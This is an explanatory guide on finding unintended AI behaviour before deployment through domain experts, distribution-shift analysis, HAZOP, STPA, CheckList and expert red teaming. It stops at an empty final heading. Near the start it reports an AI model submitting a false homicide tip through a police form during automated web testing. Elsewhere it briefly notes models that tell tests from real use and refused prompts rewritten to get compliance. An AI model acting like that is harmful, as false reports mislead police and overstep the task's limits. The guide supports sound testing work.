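# Using Domain Experts and Varied Test Conditions to Find Unintended AI Behaviour Before Deployment

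## Unintended behaviour, test conditions and distribution shift

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from examples. A developer gathers data, trains a mathematical model by adjusting it until its outputs fit the data, and then checks the model on held-out data (examples not used in training). The held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, but the finished system is deployed to hospitals, roads and customers that may differ from that source in ways the developer never considered.

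Developers can address this gap before release by asking domain experts to look for failures and by running the system under conditions unlike those in which they built it. Both practices contribute to pre-deployment assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in use. They apply to predictive models (which output something like a diagnosis or a risk score), chat models, and agents (which act through tools such as a web browser).

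### Unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour is anything a system does in ordinary use that its designers did not intend and would not accept. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam, and Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, reported that it does not seem to have diverted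 police resources. The test was automated but ran on the live internet, and no attacker was involved.

Misuse differs from unintended behaviour because the user wants the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Testing for misuse has to establish how much effort a determined person needs to get such help, whereas testing for unintended behaviour examines what the system does when nobody is trying to make it cause harm.

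Unintended behaviour also differs from a lack of ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still find its way through the level, so its failure was not a lack of ability. The distinction is less clear when a system lacks an ability and acts anyway. If a translation program cannot translate Yoruba and returns an error message, it is only limited, but if it returns fluent but wrong dosage instructions, that is behaviour its designers would not accept.

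Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm unknowingly. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. Unintended behaviour covers both, since a tester looking at a burnt-out line can seldom tell which caused it. The distinction still affects how much to expect of testing. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, but they argue this by analogy with human error and offer no experiment. The analogy is weaker for systems that can distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common.

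### Domain experts and environments

Someone has to judge what "would not accept" covers, and the developer is often not the best person to do it. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes domain experts as practitioners or scholars with knowledge of the sector, context or application area in which people use a system. It lists operators, socio-cultural analysts and members of affected communities as separate roles. A wider definition is more useful for finding failures: a domain expert is anyone with working knowledge of the field, place or community in which people will use the system, as distinct from an expert in machine learning.

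Domain experts include subject specialists, such as a radiologist who can tell that a diagnosis is wrong. They also include practitioners who work where the system will be used. A radiographer may know that one ward sends all its patients through an old portable scanner, which a professor of radiology in another city has no reason to know. People who know the local language or culture are also domain experts, because they can recognise a threat in a phrase that looks harmless in literal translation.

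Domain experts know about the environment, which is the full set of conditions a system runs in, including its inputs, users, equipment, instructions, tools and surroundings. For an X-ray classifier, the images and the machines that make them matter most. For an agent, tools and permissions matter at least as much. Without an internet connection, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have written the same tip, but no police department would have received it.

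A system's operating conditions are a written statement of the environments in which it is meant to work. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call theirs the operational design domain, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions levels of rain and maximum wind speed as typical bounds. Nobody can assume that safety guarantees hold outside these bounds. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside them. A rare European sign is more awkward for the developer, who has undertaken to handle it even though it may appear in only a handful of training images.

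### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a system was built on and those it meets in use. To describe one exactly, let x stand for an input, such as an image, and y for the right answer, such as a diagnosis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

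P(x) is how common each input is. P(y given x) is how likely each answer is once the input is known.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y given x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", but dark images, which were rare in training, are now the norm. Fog or a blurred lens can have the same effect.

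Label shift is easier to see if the joint distribution is split the other way, as P(y) × P(x given y). P(y), the frequency of each answer, changes, while P(x given y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza have a fever and 10% of other patients do. In a quiet month, 5% of a clinic's patients have influenza. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have both fever and influenza and 95 have a fever from some other cause, so a fever means influenza about 30% of the time. In an epidemic, with 30% infected, the figures are 240 and 70, and a fever means influenza about 77% of the time. A model tuned in the quiet month will now miss cases, even though influenza causes fever at the same rate as before.

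In a concept shift, P(y given x) changes while P(x) does not, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, if a health authority lowers the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, patients' readings stay the same, but some patients who were classed as healthy are now classed as ill. Concept shifts also occur between places, since a form of address that is polite in one country may be insulting in another.

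Testers need different things for each kind of shift. After a covariate shift, the old labelling rules still work, but the tester has to collect new inputs, such as photographs taken at night. After a label shift, the test data needs to match the new proportions of labels, and adjusting the model's decision threshold may be enough to fix the model. After a concept shift, the old answer key is wrong, and a developer who reuses it will mark failures as successes. Someone who knows the new answers has to write a new key. Real changes of setting often combine these shifts, as when an owner takes a car designed for US roads to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. Statisticians can measure the size of a shift, but the damage it does also depends on what the model relies on.

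### Why a held-out score can miss a failure

Suppose a hospital has two models for detecting a lung disease on X-rays, and both score 95% on held-out images from that hospital. Model A relies on a real sign of the disease, which matches the true diagnosis in 95% of patients both there and elsewhere. Model B relies on a small mark that one scanner leaves on its images. The hospital sends most of its suspected cases to that scanner, so the mark matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. At a second hospital, the mark is unrelated to the disease and matches the diagnosis 50% of the time. Of 1,000 patients at the second hospital, model A gets 950 right and model B gets 500, which is no better than chance.

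More held-out data from the first hospital would not have helped the developer choose between the models, because both score 95% there. Increasing the test set from 1,000 images to 100,000 would only reduce the margin of error from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.14. Comparing the models case by case would show that they differ, but not which one to trust. If the sign and the mark are wrong independently, the models agree on 90.5% of the first hospital's images (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and each is right on half of the other 9.5%. At the second hospital they disagree on half of the images, and model A is right in 95% of those cases.

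Which kind of shift this is depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole image, and the image is enough to settle the diagnosis, a radiologist gives the same answer at both hospitals. Only the mix of marks and disease has changed, which is a covariate shift. If the input is the mark alone, the chance of disease given the mark has fallen (from 95% to 50%, assuming half the patients are ill), which has the form of a concept shift.

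*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a model very like model B. The researchers took real chest X-rays with their original disease labels from a collection called PadChest, and selected samples so that disease and the way the X-ray was acquired always went together. The model they trained scored 97.9% on validation images that kept this link and about 40% on test images that broke it. The researchers made the link perfect on purpose, and their sample does not represent PadChest as a whole, so the experiment shows how far a score can fall but does not measure how often this happens.

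Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but lacks the intended connection to it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital-specific markers among the usual cues. A model can encode such a cue without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and reports an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a large model for pathology images. Zhang filtered the model's internal features to remove traces of the source hospital. The AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The features had therefore contained information about the hospital, but identifying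 disease hardly depended on it. To find out whether a model relies on a cue, a tester has to change the cue, keep the clinical content fixed, and see whether the prediction changes.

### Underspecification

Models A and B illustrate a general problem that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many models with equally strong held-out scores. Nothing in the pipeline then favours a model that uses the sign over one that uses the mark, so the result may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order in which it receives the data.

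D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds, then ran stress tests, which probe conditions that matter in use but that the standard test leaves out. Fifty image classifiers scored 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of only 0.11 points. On some sets of corrupted images, such as pixelated or blurred ones, their scores varied by orders of magnitude more (D'Amour and Heller, 2021, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*). Models that did well on one type of corruption did not necessarily do well on another. Ten models for detecting eye disease performed differently from one another on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Models for skin conditions performed differently within individual skin-type groups, although their overall accuracy was stable. Medical researchers have long used the term "external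 validation" for the kind of check that would have separated models A and B. It means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in building it.

There is some evidence that larger models vary less with the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models with different seeds assign to the next word. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. But the larger models agreed less on infrequent words, and models that agree on average text may still disagree in unusual conditions. Tests of behaviour are less encouraging. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition models that differed only in seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of one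 another on familiar recordings, but 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection. Part of the increase came from the recordings being harder, and most of it came from the change of domain. Models with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Chat models also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), further training of a small language model on the same data and with the same settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

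A developer who wants model A therefore has to state and test requirements that go beyond the held-out score. D'Amour and Heller say that doing this well requires engaging fully with the context of use, understanding how people collected the data and, often, having domain expertise. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework likewise gives subject experts a role in aligning tests with requirements and deployment conditions. Experts can identify the conditions worth testing and the standard of acceptable behaviour in each, but evidence is needed to show whether they find failures that others miss. A radiographer who knows which scanner leaves a mark can tell the developer to vary it, and a clinician can say which missed diagnoses no hospital would tolerate. Neither can tell from the 95% score whether the model depends on the mark. The developer can find out by testing whether the behaviour holds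 when the mark changes, but a tester who had never heard of the mark might vary only brightness and blur.

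## Deciding with experts which conditions to test

A developer can vary the scanner mark only after somebody has listed it as something to vary. To make that list, the developer writes down what the system should do and under which conditions, works out with domain experts what can vary and what would be harmful, ranks the results, and turns the highest-ranked ones into tests. The developer does all of this before anyone builds a test set or recruits testers.

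### From operating conditions to tests

Suppose a hospital wants a triage assistant for its emergency department. A chat model reads the complaint that a patient types on a tablet, along with the vital signs a nurse has measured, and proposes an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), but the nurse decides. The operating conditions might fill a page: patients aged 16 and over, complaints in English or Spanish, vital signs from the hospital's own monitors, at most 200 patients a day, and a nurse always at the desk. The developer also describes the intended behaviour, which is to propose a level, give a one-sentence reason, and ask for a missing measurement instead of guessing it. Some regulators require such a statement anyway. It is useful to testers because every line sets a boundary they can test, for example with a patient who turns 16 next week or one who writes half in Spanish.

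The document also needs to cover what the assistant should decline to do. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, treats advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a risk even when it is correct, and explicitly calls for testing whether the feature refuses or redirects such requests. Patients will ask the triage assistant whether they can take another ibuprofen. A developer might count a correct answer as a success, while the hospital might count it as unlicensed medical advice. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, describe a similar gap in personnel departments, where experts may insist that certain accurate readings of policy always carry a disclaimer. They therefore recommend that domain experts own the specification from the start.

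The developer and the experts use the document to list what can vary and what could go wrong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests asking how each feature can fail, which risks the existing safeguards don't cover, and what happens if a safeguard fails. It also recommends mapping all the categories and variations before choosing any test cases, then sampling from each category. A team that starts by writing prompts will probably write many prompts of the kind that comes easily to mind.

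Ranking usually combines how often a condition occurs with how bad a failure would be. If the department sees 60,000 patients a year, perhaps 6,000 will misspell an important word, and perhaps 60 will be bleeding internally while taking a beta blocker, a drug that can keep the pulse normal when it should be racing. A mistake over a misspelling might waste ten minutes, but a missed bleed might kill the patient. How often the assistant fails in each condition also matters, and nobody knows that before the test. The Singapore institute's approach to the worst cases is to name some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to fix and retest until they no longer appear.

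Each condition near the top of the ranking then needs an input, an expected behaviour and a rule for passing. To test the beta blocker condition, two triage nurses could write 20 cases in which the patient has a normal pulse, a complaint that suggests bleeding, and a beta blocker on the medication list. Before seeing any of the assistant's output, they would agree that each case should be level 1 or 2. The assistant would fail a case if it proposed level 3, 4 or 5.

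### Guide-word review (HAZOP)

Experts know more than they can recall when someone simply asks them what might go wrong. Safety engineers have long used structured reviews to draw it out. One of these, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). The group divides the system into parts and chooses parameters that describe each part. It then applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", to every parameter. For each combination the experts ask what the deviation would mean, what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. A few rows for the triage assistant might look like this:

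| Part and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint: content | Part of | Patient types "feel sick" and leaves out the chest pain | Urgency too low | Delete the key symptom from full cases and see whether the assistant asks |
| Complaint: writer | Other than | A daughter types for her father and writes "I" | Assistant assumes a younger patient | Same case in the patient's and a relative's words |
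| Vital signs: time | Early | Nurse measured the pulse 90 minutes ago | Assistant treats an old reading as current | Same reading, 5 and 90 minutes old |
| Vital signs: oxygen level | More | Finger sensor reads too high, as it can on dark skin | Urgency too low | Normal reading with severe breathlessness in the complaint |

A software engineer could have thought of the old reading. The oxygen sensor needs someone who knows how the devices behave on real patients.

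*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision on a much larger scale. It modelled a vision system as a flow of information from light sources, through air and objects, to a camera and an algorithm. The model had seven parts, described by 52 parameters, and combining each parameter with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three people covered each part independently before the group compared results. For example, applying the guide word "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects produced an entry in which identical objects stand in a regular pattern and the algorithm confuses one with another. The finished list had 947 entries and took nine experts a year.

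Six experts then selected the entries that matter for stereo vision, in which software estimates distance from two camera images. They kept 289 and marked the areas of standard test images where those hazards appeared. On two collections of indoor scenes, six algorithms had rates of wrong pixels 1.15 to 1.97 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole image. Results on a third collection, of street scenes, were erratic because more than half of the true distances were missing. So the experts had listed conditions that are difficult, at least for these algorithms, which matched images by hand-designed rules rather than by learning from examples. It is less clear whether the experts needed the guide words, because no comparison group made a list without them.

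HAZOP's results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vague or there are too many or too few guide words. Elhosary (2024) adds that HAZOP needs a trained facilitator, can overlook hazards that no guide word suggests, and examines single events rather than combinations. Most projects also can't spare a year of nine experts' time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute sweep without automated help, using guide words adapted to decisions about AI, such as "deferred" and "assumed".

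### Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

A triage assistant can cause harm even when every part works as intended, for example if nurses come to trust it too much. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such cases by treating safety as a control problem. It is based on an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, and it has four steps.

The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. In triage, these include a patient's death, a breach of privacy and hours of wasted nursing time. The analysts then identify hazards that could lead to a loss, such as a seriously ill patient sitting unobserved in the waiting room, and separate what the hospital and the developer can control from what they can't.

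Next, the analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The nurse controls the patient's place in the queue. The assistant sends the nurse a proposal. Managers set the rules for overriding a proposal, and the developer updates the model. If the diagram has no arrow from the nurses' overrides back to the developer, they have already found a problem.

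The third step is to work out, for each control action, when it would be unsafe to omit it, to carry it out, to carry it out too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, it is unsafe for the nurse not to override a wrong proposal. It is also unsafe to let a level 4 proposal stand for four hours while the patient gets worse.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The nurse may fail to override because the assistant was right about the last 200 patients, or because managers require a written explanation for every override. Examining the model alone would not reveal either cause, so testers can plant wrong proposals in a simulated busy shift, with the override form in use, and count how many the nurses catch.

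Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps could be applied to AI with some changes. The sepsis alert is advice if hospital policy lets physicians ignore it, but it in effect controls them if they have to follow it. One hazard was a misdiagnosis by a clinician who overtrusts or misreads an imperfect alert, which an audit of the model's accuracy and fairness could miss. They also added a class of scenarios for AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards.

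The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with subject experts. For the sepsis system, however, the initial information came mainly from a published article and one meeting with the machine-learning developer and a data scientist, which is little to base an analysis of clinicians' behaviour on. The study also has no count of how many hazards later occurred, so it is evidence that STPA can identify plausible hazards for AI systems, but weaker evidence that it finds the important ones.

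Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, examined a clinician working with a diagnostic model. They derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions. The unsafe actions included accepting the model's diagnosis without checking it and disregarding its advice. They deliberately left out data quality, failures of the algorithm and the imaging equipment, so their analysis would not have covered the scanner mark. They also compared two methods of highlighting what the model had relied on, as a way to measure one concern, misleading explanations. The two methods' highlights overlapped by only 0.13 on average across 40 skin images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat low agreement as a warning sign, but have not yet tested with clinicians whether it goes with more mistakes.

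Domain experts can share the work with hazard analysts and language models. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes a hospital's analysis of a radiotherapy machine that adjusts to movement in real time. The clinical team helped to define the losses and hazards, and four physicists with experience of hazard analysis modelled the system. Language models can do some of the drafting. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues for a light version of STPA with such help, early in development when the design can still change. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one of these tools and identified hazards including a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed while it still contains validation errors.

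### CheckList and its successors

HAZOP and STPA end in written descriptions, and someone still has to turn these into inputs that a computer can run. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this step systematic for language software with a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, typing errors or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test:

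- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. "Crushing chest pain and sweating" should get level 1 or 2.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as a different surname.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a known way, if at all. Adding "and I fainted twice" should never lower the urgency.

Invariance and directional tests save expert time because nobody has to supply the right level for each case. An expert still has to confirm that the change is harmless. For a patient with lower abdominal pain, for example, replacing "Maria" with "Mario" rules out an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency, but a programmer might see the change as trivial.

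Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial systems for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed very simple tests. Google's got 54.2% of cases like "The food is not poor" wrong. They also ran a user study with 18 people from industry and universities, all with training in language processing. Each had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group had no help, one received short descriptions of capabilities to test, and one also received templates for generating many cases at once. The averages per person were:

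| Group (six people each) | Tests written | Capabilities tested | Cases per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Capabilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Capabilities and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

A test counted as a bug if the participant rated its failures at least 3 out of 5 for severity. When a new user rated the failures again, the totals were nearly identical. Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities, and the templates added few bugs. However, the groups were small, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already used the same list to find failures in the same model, so it covered areas where the model was known to fail. The participants knew about language software in general, but only one had worked on this task before. The study therefore supports giving testers a list, but doesn't show what domain experts would add to it.

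In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to come up with roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. They found many unknown bugs in a product they already tested carefully, including on negation. The team did not hold a comparison session without CheckList.

Sentences about bad food no longer challenge leading chat models much, but researchers still use the approach. *AutoTestForge* (2025) describes versions for hate speech, clinical text and 12 types of language, and criticises the original for its laborious templates and for missing interactions between capabilities. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies the approach to large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

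Other successors start from a document instead of a general list of capabilities. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extracts a specification from the prompt that instructs a model and generates tests from it. Across 22 prompts and four models, its tests produced more invalid outputs than those of a carefully built baseline generator. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) derive tests from the safety claims that developers publish about their models. They rewrote prompts that two models had refused to see whether the models would then comply. Automated classifiers flagged 312 apparent failures, but people confirmed only 19. In the other 293, the rewriting had changed what the prompt asked for or the model had not really complied. Their prompts concern misuse, but a hospital that generates triage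 cases by machine would have the same problem, since a rewritten case may deserve a different triage level.

### Combinations of conditions

The case of the bleeding patient who takes a beta blocker is dangerous because it combines two conditions, and a list with one condition per row can miss such combinations. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work. Suppose the triage team chooses five factors with four settings each: who types the complaint, the patient's age band, the age of the vital signs, the patient's medication, and the style of the wording. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. If two nurses each spend five minutes per combination agreeing on the right triage level, the answer key alone takes about 170 hours of nursing time.

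Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings at least once. Five factors with four settings each form 10 pairs of factors, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, which makes 160 pairs to cover. One run fixes a setting for all five factors and so covers 10 pairs. At least 16 runs are therefore needed, and in this case 16 are enough. The tester runs all 16 combinations of the first two factors and uses a Latin square to assign the settings of each of the other three. A Latin square here is a four-by-four grid in which each setting appears once in every row and column. The tester chooses the three squares so that no pair of settings repeats.

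This saves 98% of the runs, but it is likely to miss failures that need three settings at once. There are 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 triples of settings, which makes 640 triples in all. Each run covers 10 triples, so the 16 runs cover 160. Suppose the assistant fails only when a relative types the complaint, the patient takes a beta blocker, and the vital signs are 90 minutes old. Unless the team happened to favour that triple, the design has a three in four chance of missing it. A larger design of 64 runs can cover all 640 triples.

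Chat models can give different answers to the same input. If the assistant fails half the time under the dangerous triple, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the problem. Running each of the 64 combinations five times reduces that chance to about 3% and takes 320 runs, less than a third of the full 1,024.

Experts can also choose combinations directly and rule out impossible ones. For example, a nurse can point out that an old pulse reading and a beta blocker both make a sick patient look well, and the team can test that combination with one more run. But experts can't point out an interaction that nobody suspects, so the team still needs the systematic design. That design assumes that the team can list the factors. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for robots that take open-ended instructions, and derives hazards from the attributes of a situation instead. For example,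 asking a robot to warm a drink may be hazardous only if the cup is metal and the nearest appliance is a microwave oven.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The largest published account of how organisations make these choices comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's summariser of medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's email generator. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

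Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen prioritised inaccurate or incomplete output, nine breaches of rules specific to their use, and nine unsafe content. Some teams started from a general framework of AI risks and rated each item for their application, which suits organisations that have to satisfy a regulator. Others started with what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, which was often faster but could require them to justify their choices later. The risks could be specific to a country. Fourtitude, a Malaysian firm with a customer-service chatbot, was most concerned about content that might offend local religious, cultural or racial sensitivities, and the testers wrote attacks specific to that setting.

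The teams rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check general risks such as unsafe content. They mostly used test data made for the application, often adding simulated edge cases or adversarial prompts. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating suitable data. Experts helped at every stage, from narrowing the risks to interpreting the results, and the foundation concluded that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. At Changi General Hospital, a designated medical practitioner took part. The foundation used a colonoscopy report to show why experts are needed. A standard score for summaries may give every claim equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

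Teams spent so long deciding what and how to test that they had little time left to run the tests, and most used only a few hundred cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The pilot is good evidence of how teams plan tests, but it doesn't show how many failures those plans caught, because the organisers chose not to see the results. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some with limited groups of users, so several teams could draw on experience from real use that they would not have before a first release.

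### How the choice of conditions goes wrong

The easiest way to choose conditions is to copy them from an existing benchmark, but the developer then misses whatever the benchmark leaves out. Zendel and colleagues looked for their 289 stereo-vision hazards in three standard test collections and found 34, 57 and 76 of them. A developer guided by the best of the three would have left 213 untested. All three collections largely lacked effects from several light sources, from the air between camera and object, and from the sensor. The Singapore institute warns of the same problem with leaderboards for language models, since a model that scores well may still fail once a developer connects it to a hospital's data and procedures.

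Another mistake is to bring in experts after the design is fixed. A nurse who receives 500 finished triage cases can correct the urgency levels, but by then the budget has been set without cases in which a relative does the typing. Consulting experts late also hides disagreements among them. Gren and Dobslaw found that validation often exposed conflicting interpretations of policy among senior experts, and they recommend settling these while the organisation is still gathering the knowledge the system relies on. They report that systems typically needed three to five rounds of refinement to meet the experts' standards. Their evidence is experience from early deployments, which they did not compare with projects that involved experts late.

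Hazards that nobody in the group has met are the hardest to identify. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, chosen to differ from one another, work separately and then compare their lists. Groups can also draw on records of past incidents for experience they lack. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language-model tool that uses NASA's collection of aviation safety reports to propose combinations of factors, each linked to its source events, for experts to review. Its best version produced combinations about as realistic as those from dedicated statistical methods. A hospital could use its own incident reports in a similar way, but they will contain few cases of a nurse misled by a chat model if the hospital has never used one. Even careful teams should expect to miss some conditions. Gren and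 Dobslaw give the example of employees who ask a personnel assistant how holiday entitlement interacts with parental leave, a combination that the experts' test cases might well leave out.

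## Recruiting, briefing and recording expert testers

Some of the conditions that a plan leaves out are found only when a domain expert uses the system and follows up an answer that looks wrong. Expert red teaming is an organised search by domain experts for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly. The name comes from war games in which red stood for the enemy, and much red teaming still imitates attackers, but Microsoft's AI red team also plays ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker does, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

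In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed earlier exercises and found no agreed structure for running them, so each organiser has to decide whom to recruit, what to show them and what to ask.

### Choosing the testers

The hospital with the triage assistant would want triage nurses as testers, because they know which complaints sound trivial but aren't. Vomit that looks like coffee grounds, for example, suggests bleeding in the stomach. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting from open questions about the system and recruiting people who can answer them. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for the chat model GPT-4, and to experience with misleading or biased images for the image generator DALL-E 3.

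The number of testers depends on how many kinds of knowledge the system needs. Before launching GPT-4o, a general model that can also speak, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The hospital needs far fewer, but a nurse, a paramedic and a Spanish-speaking receptionist will probably find more problems than three nurses from the same shift would.

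Internal testers can start early, know the first test results, and can work on material that a company can't show to outsiders. External testers bring knowledge that the staff lack, and they have less reason to want the model to do well. At OpenAI, staff usually set the first priorities for testing, and outsiders then refine or widen them. Working closely with the developers can also narrow what testers look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One of them said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the bugs they expect from that training, and become less creative.

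Subject specialists can't replace users as testers. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped design. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but they often confused or dissatisfied users when a chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten them. A triage nurse might likewise approve a question that a frightened patient can't answer, so the hospital should also recruit some former patients.

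### Access, time and terms

Testing an early version without safeguards shows developers how the model itself behaves while there is still time to change it. However, the findings may be out of date by release, and Ahmad and colleagues note that such versions are often harder to use. A nearly finished version with safeguards is closer to what users will get. The released product is the most realistic to test, but users may encounter a failure before the testers do. A hospital could have the same nurses try both an early version and a nearly finished one. GPT-4o's testers tested successive versions over several months.

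The interface also affects which failures testers find. Direct access to the model lets them run many inputs with a script, and a screen that shows several answers side by side makes the answers easier to compare. The product's own screen is better for finding failures in ordinary use. For example, if the tablet in a waiting room cuts off complaints after 200 characters, a nurse who tests the model in a plain text box won't discover the problem.

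The organiser can let testers explore freely or give them named risks to investigate. Ahmad and colleagues recommend open instructions for discovering new risks, while named risks and fixed report formats produce more comparable data. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, a failure few people would have listed in advance. It therefore makes sense to start with open exploration, then use named risks to follow up what testers find.

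Testers who see an unreleased model usually have to keep it confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms that require outside assessors to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which never depends on the results. Confidentiality lets a company share more, but an assessor who thinks the company has ignored a serious failure can't say so in public without permission. Early access can also give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

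Some testing is distressing, especially when the system is one that people turn to in a crisis. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to stop when they need to. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support.

### What the instructions change

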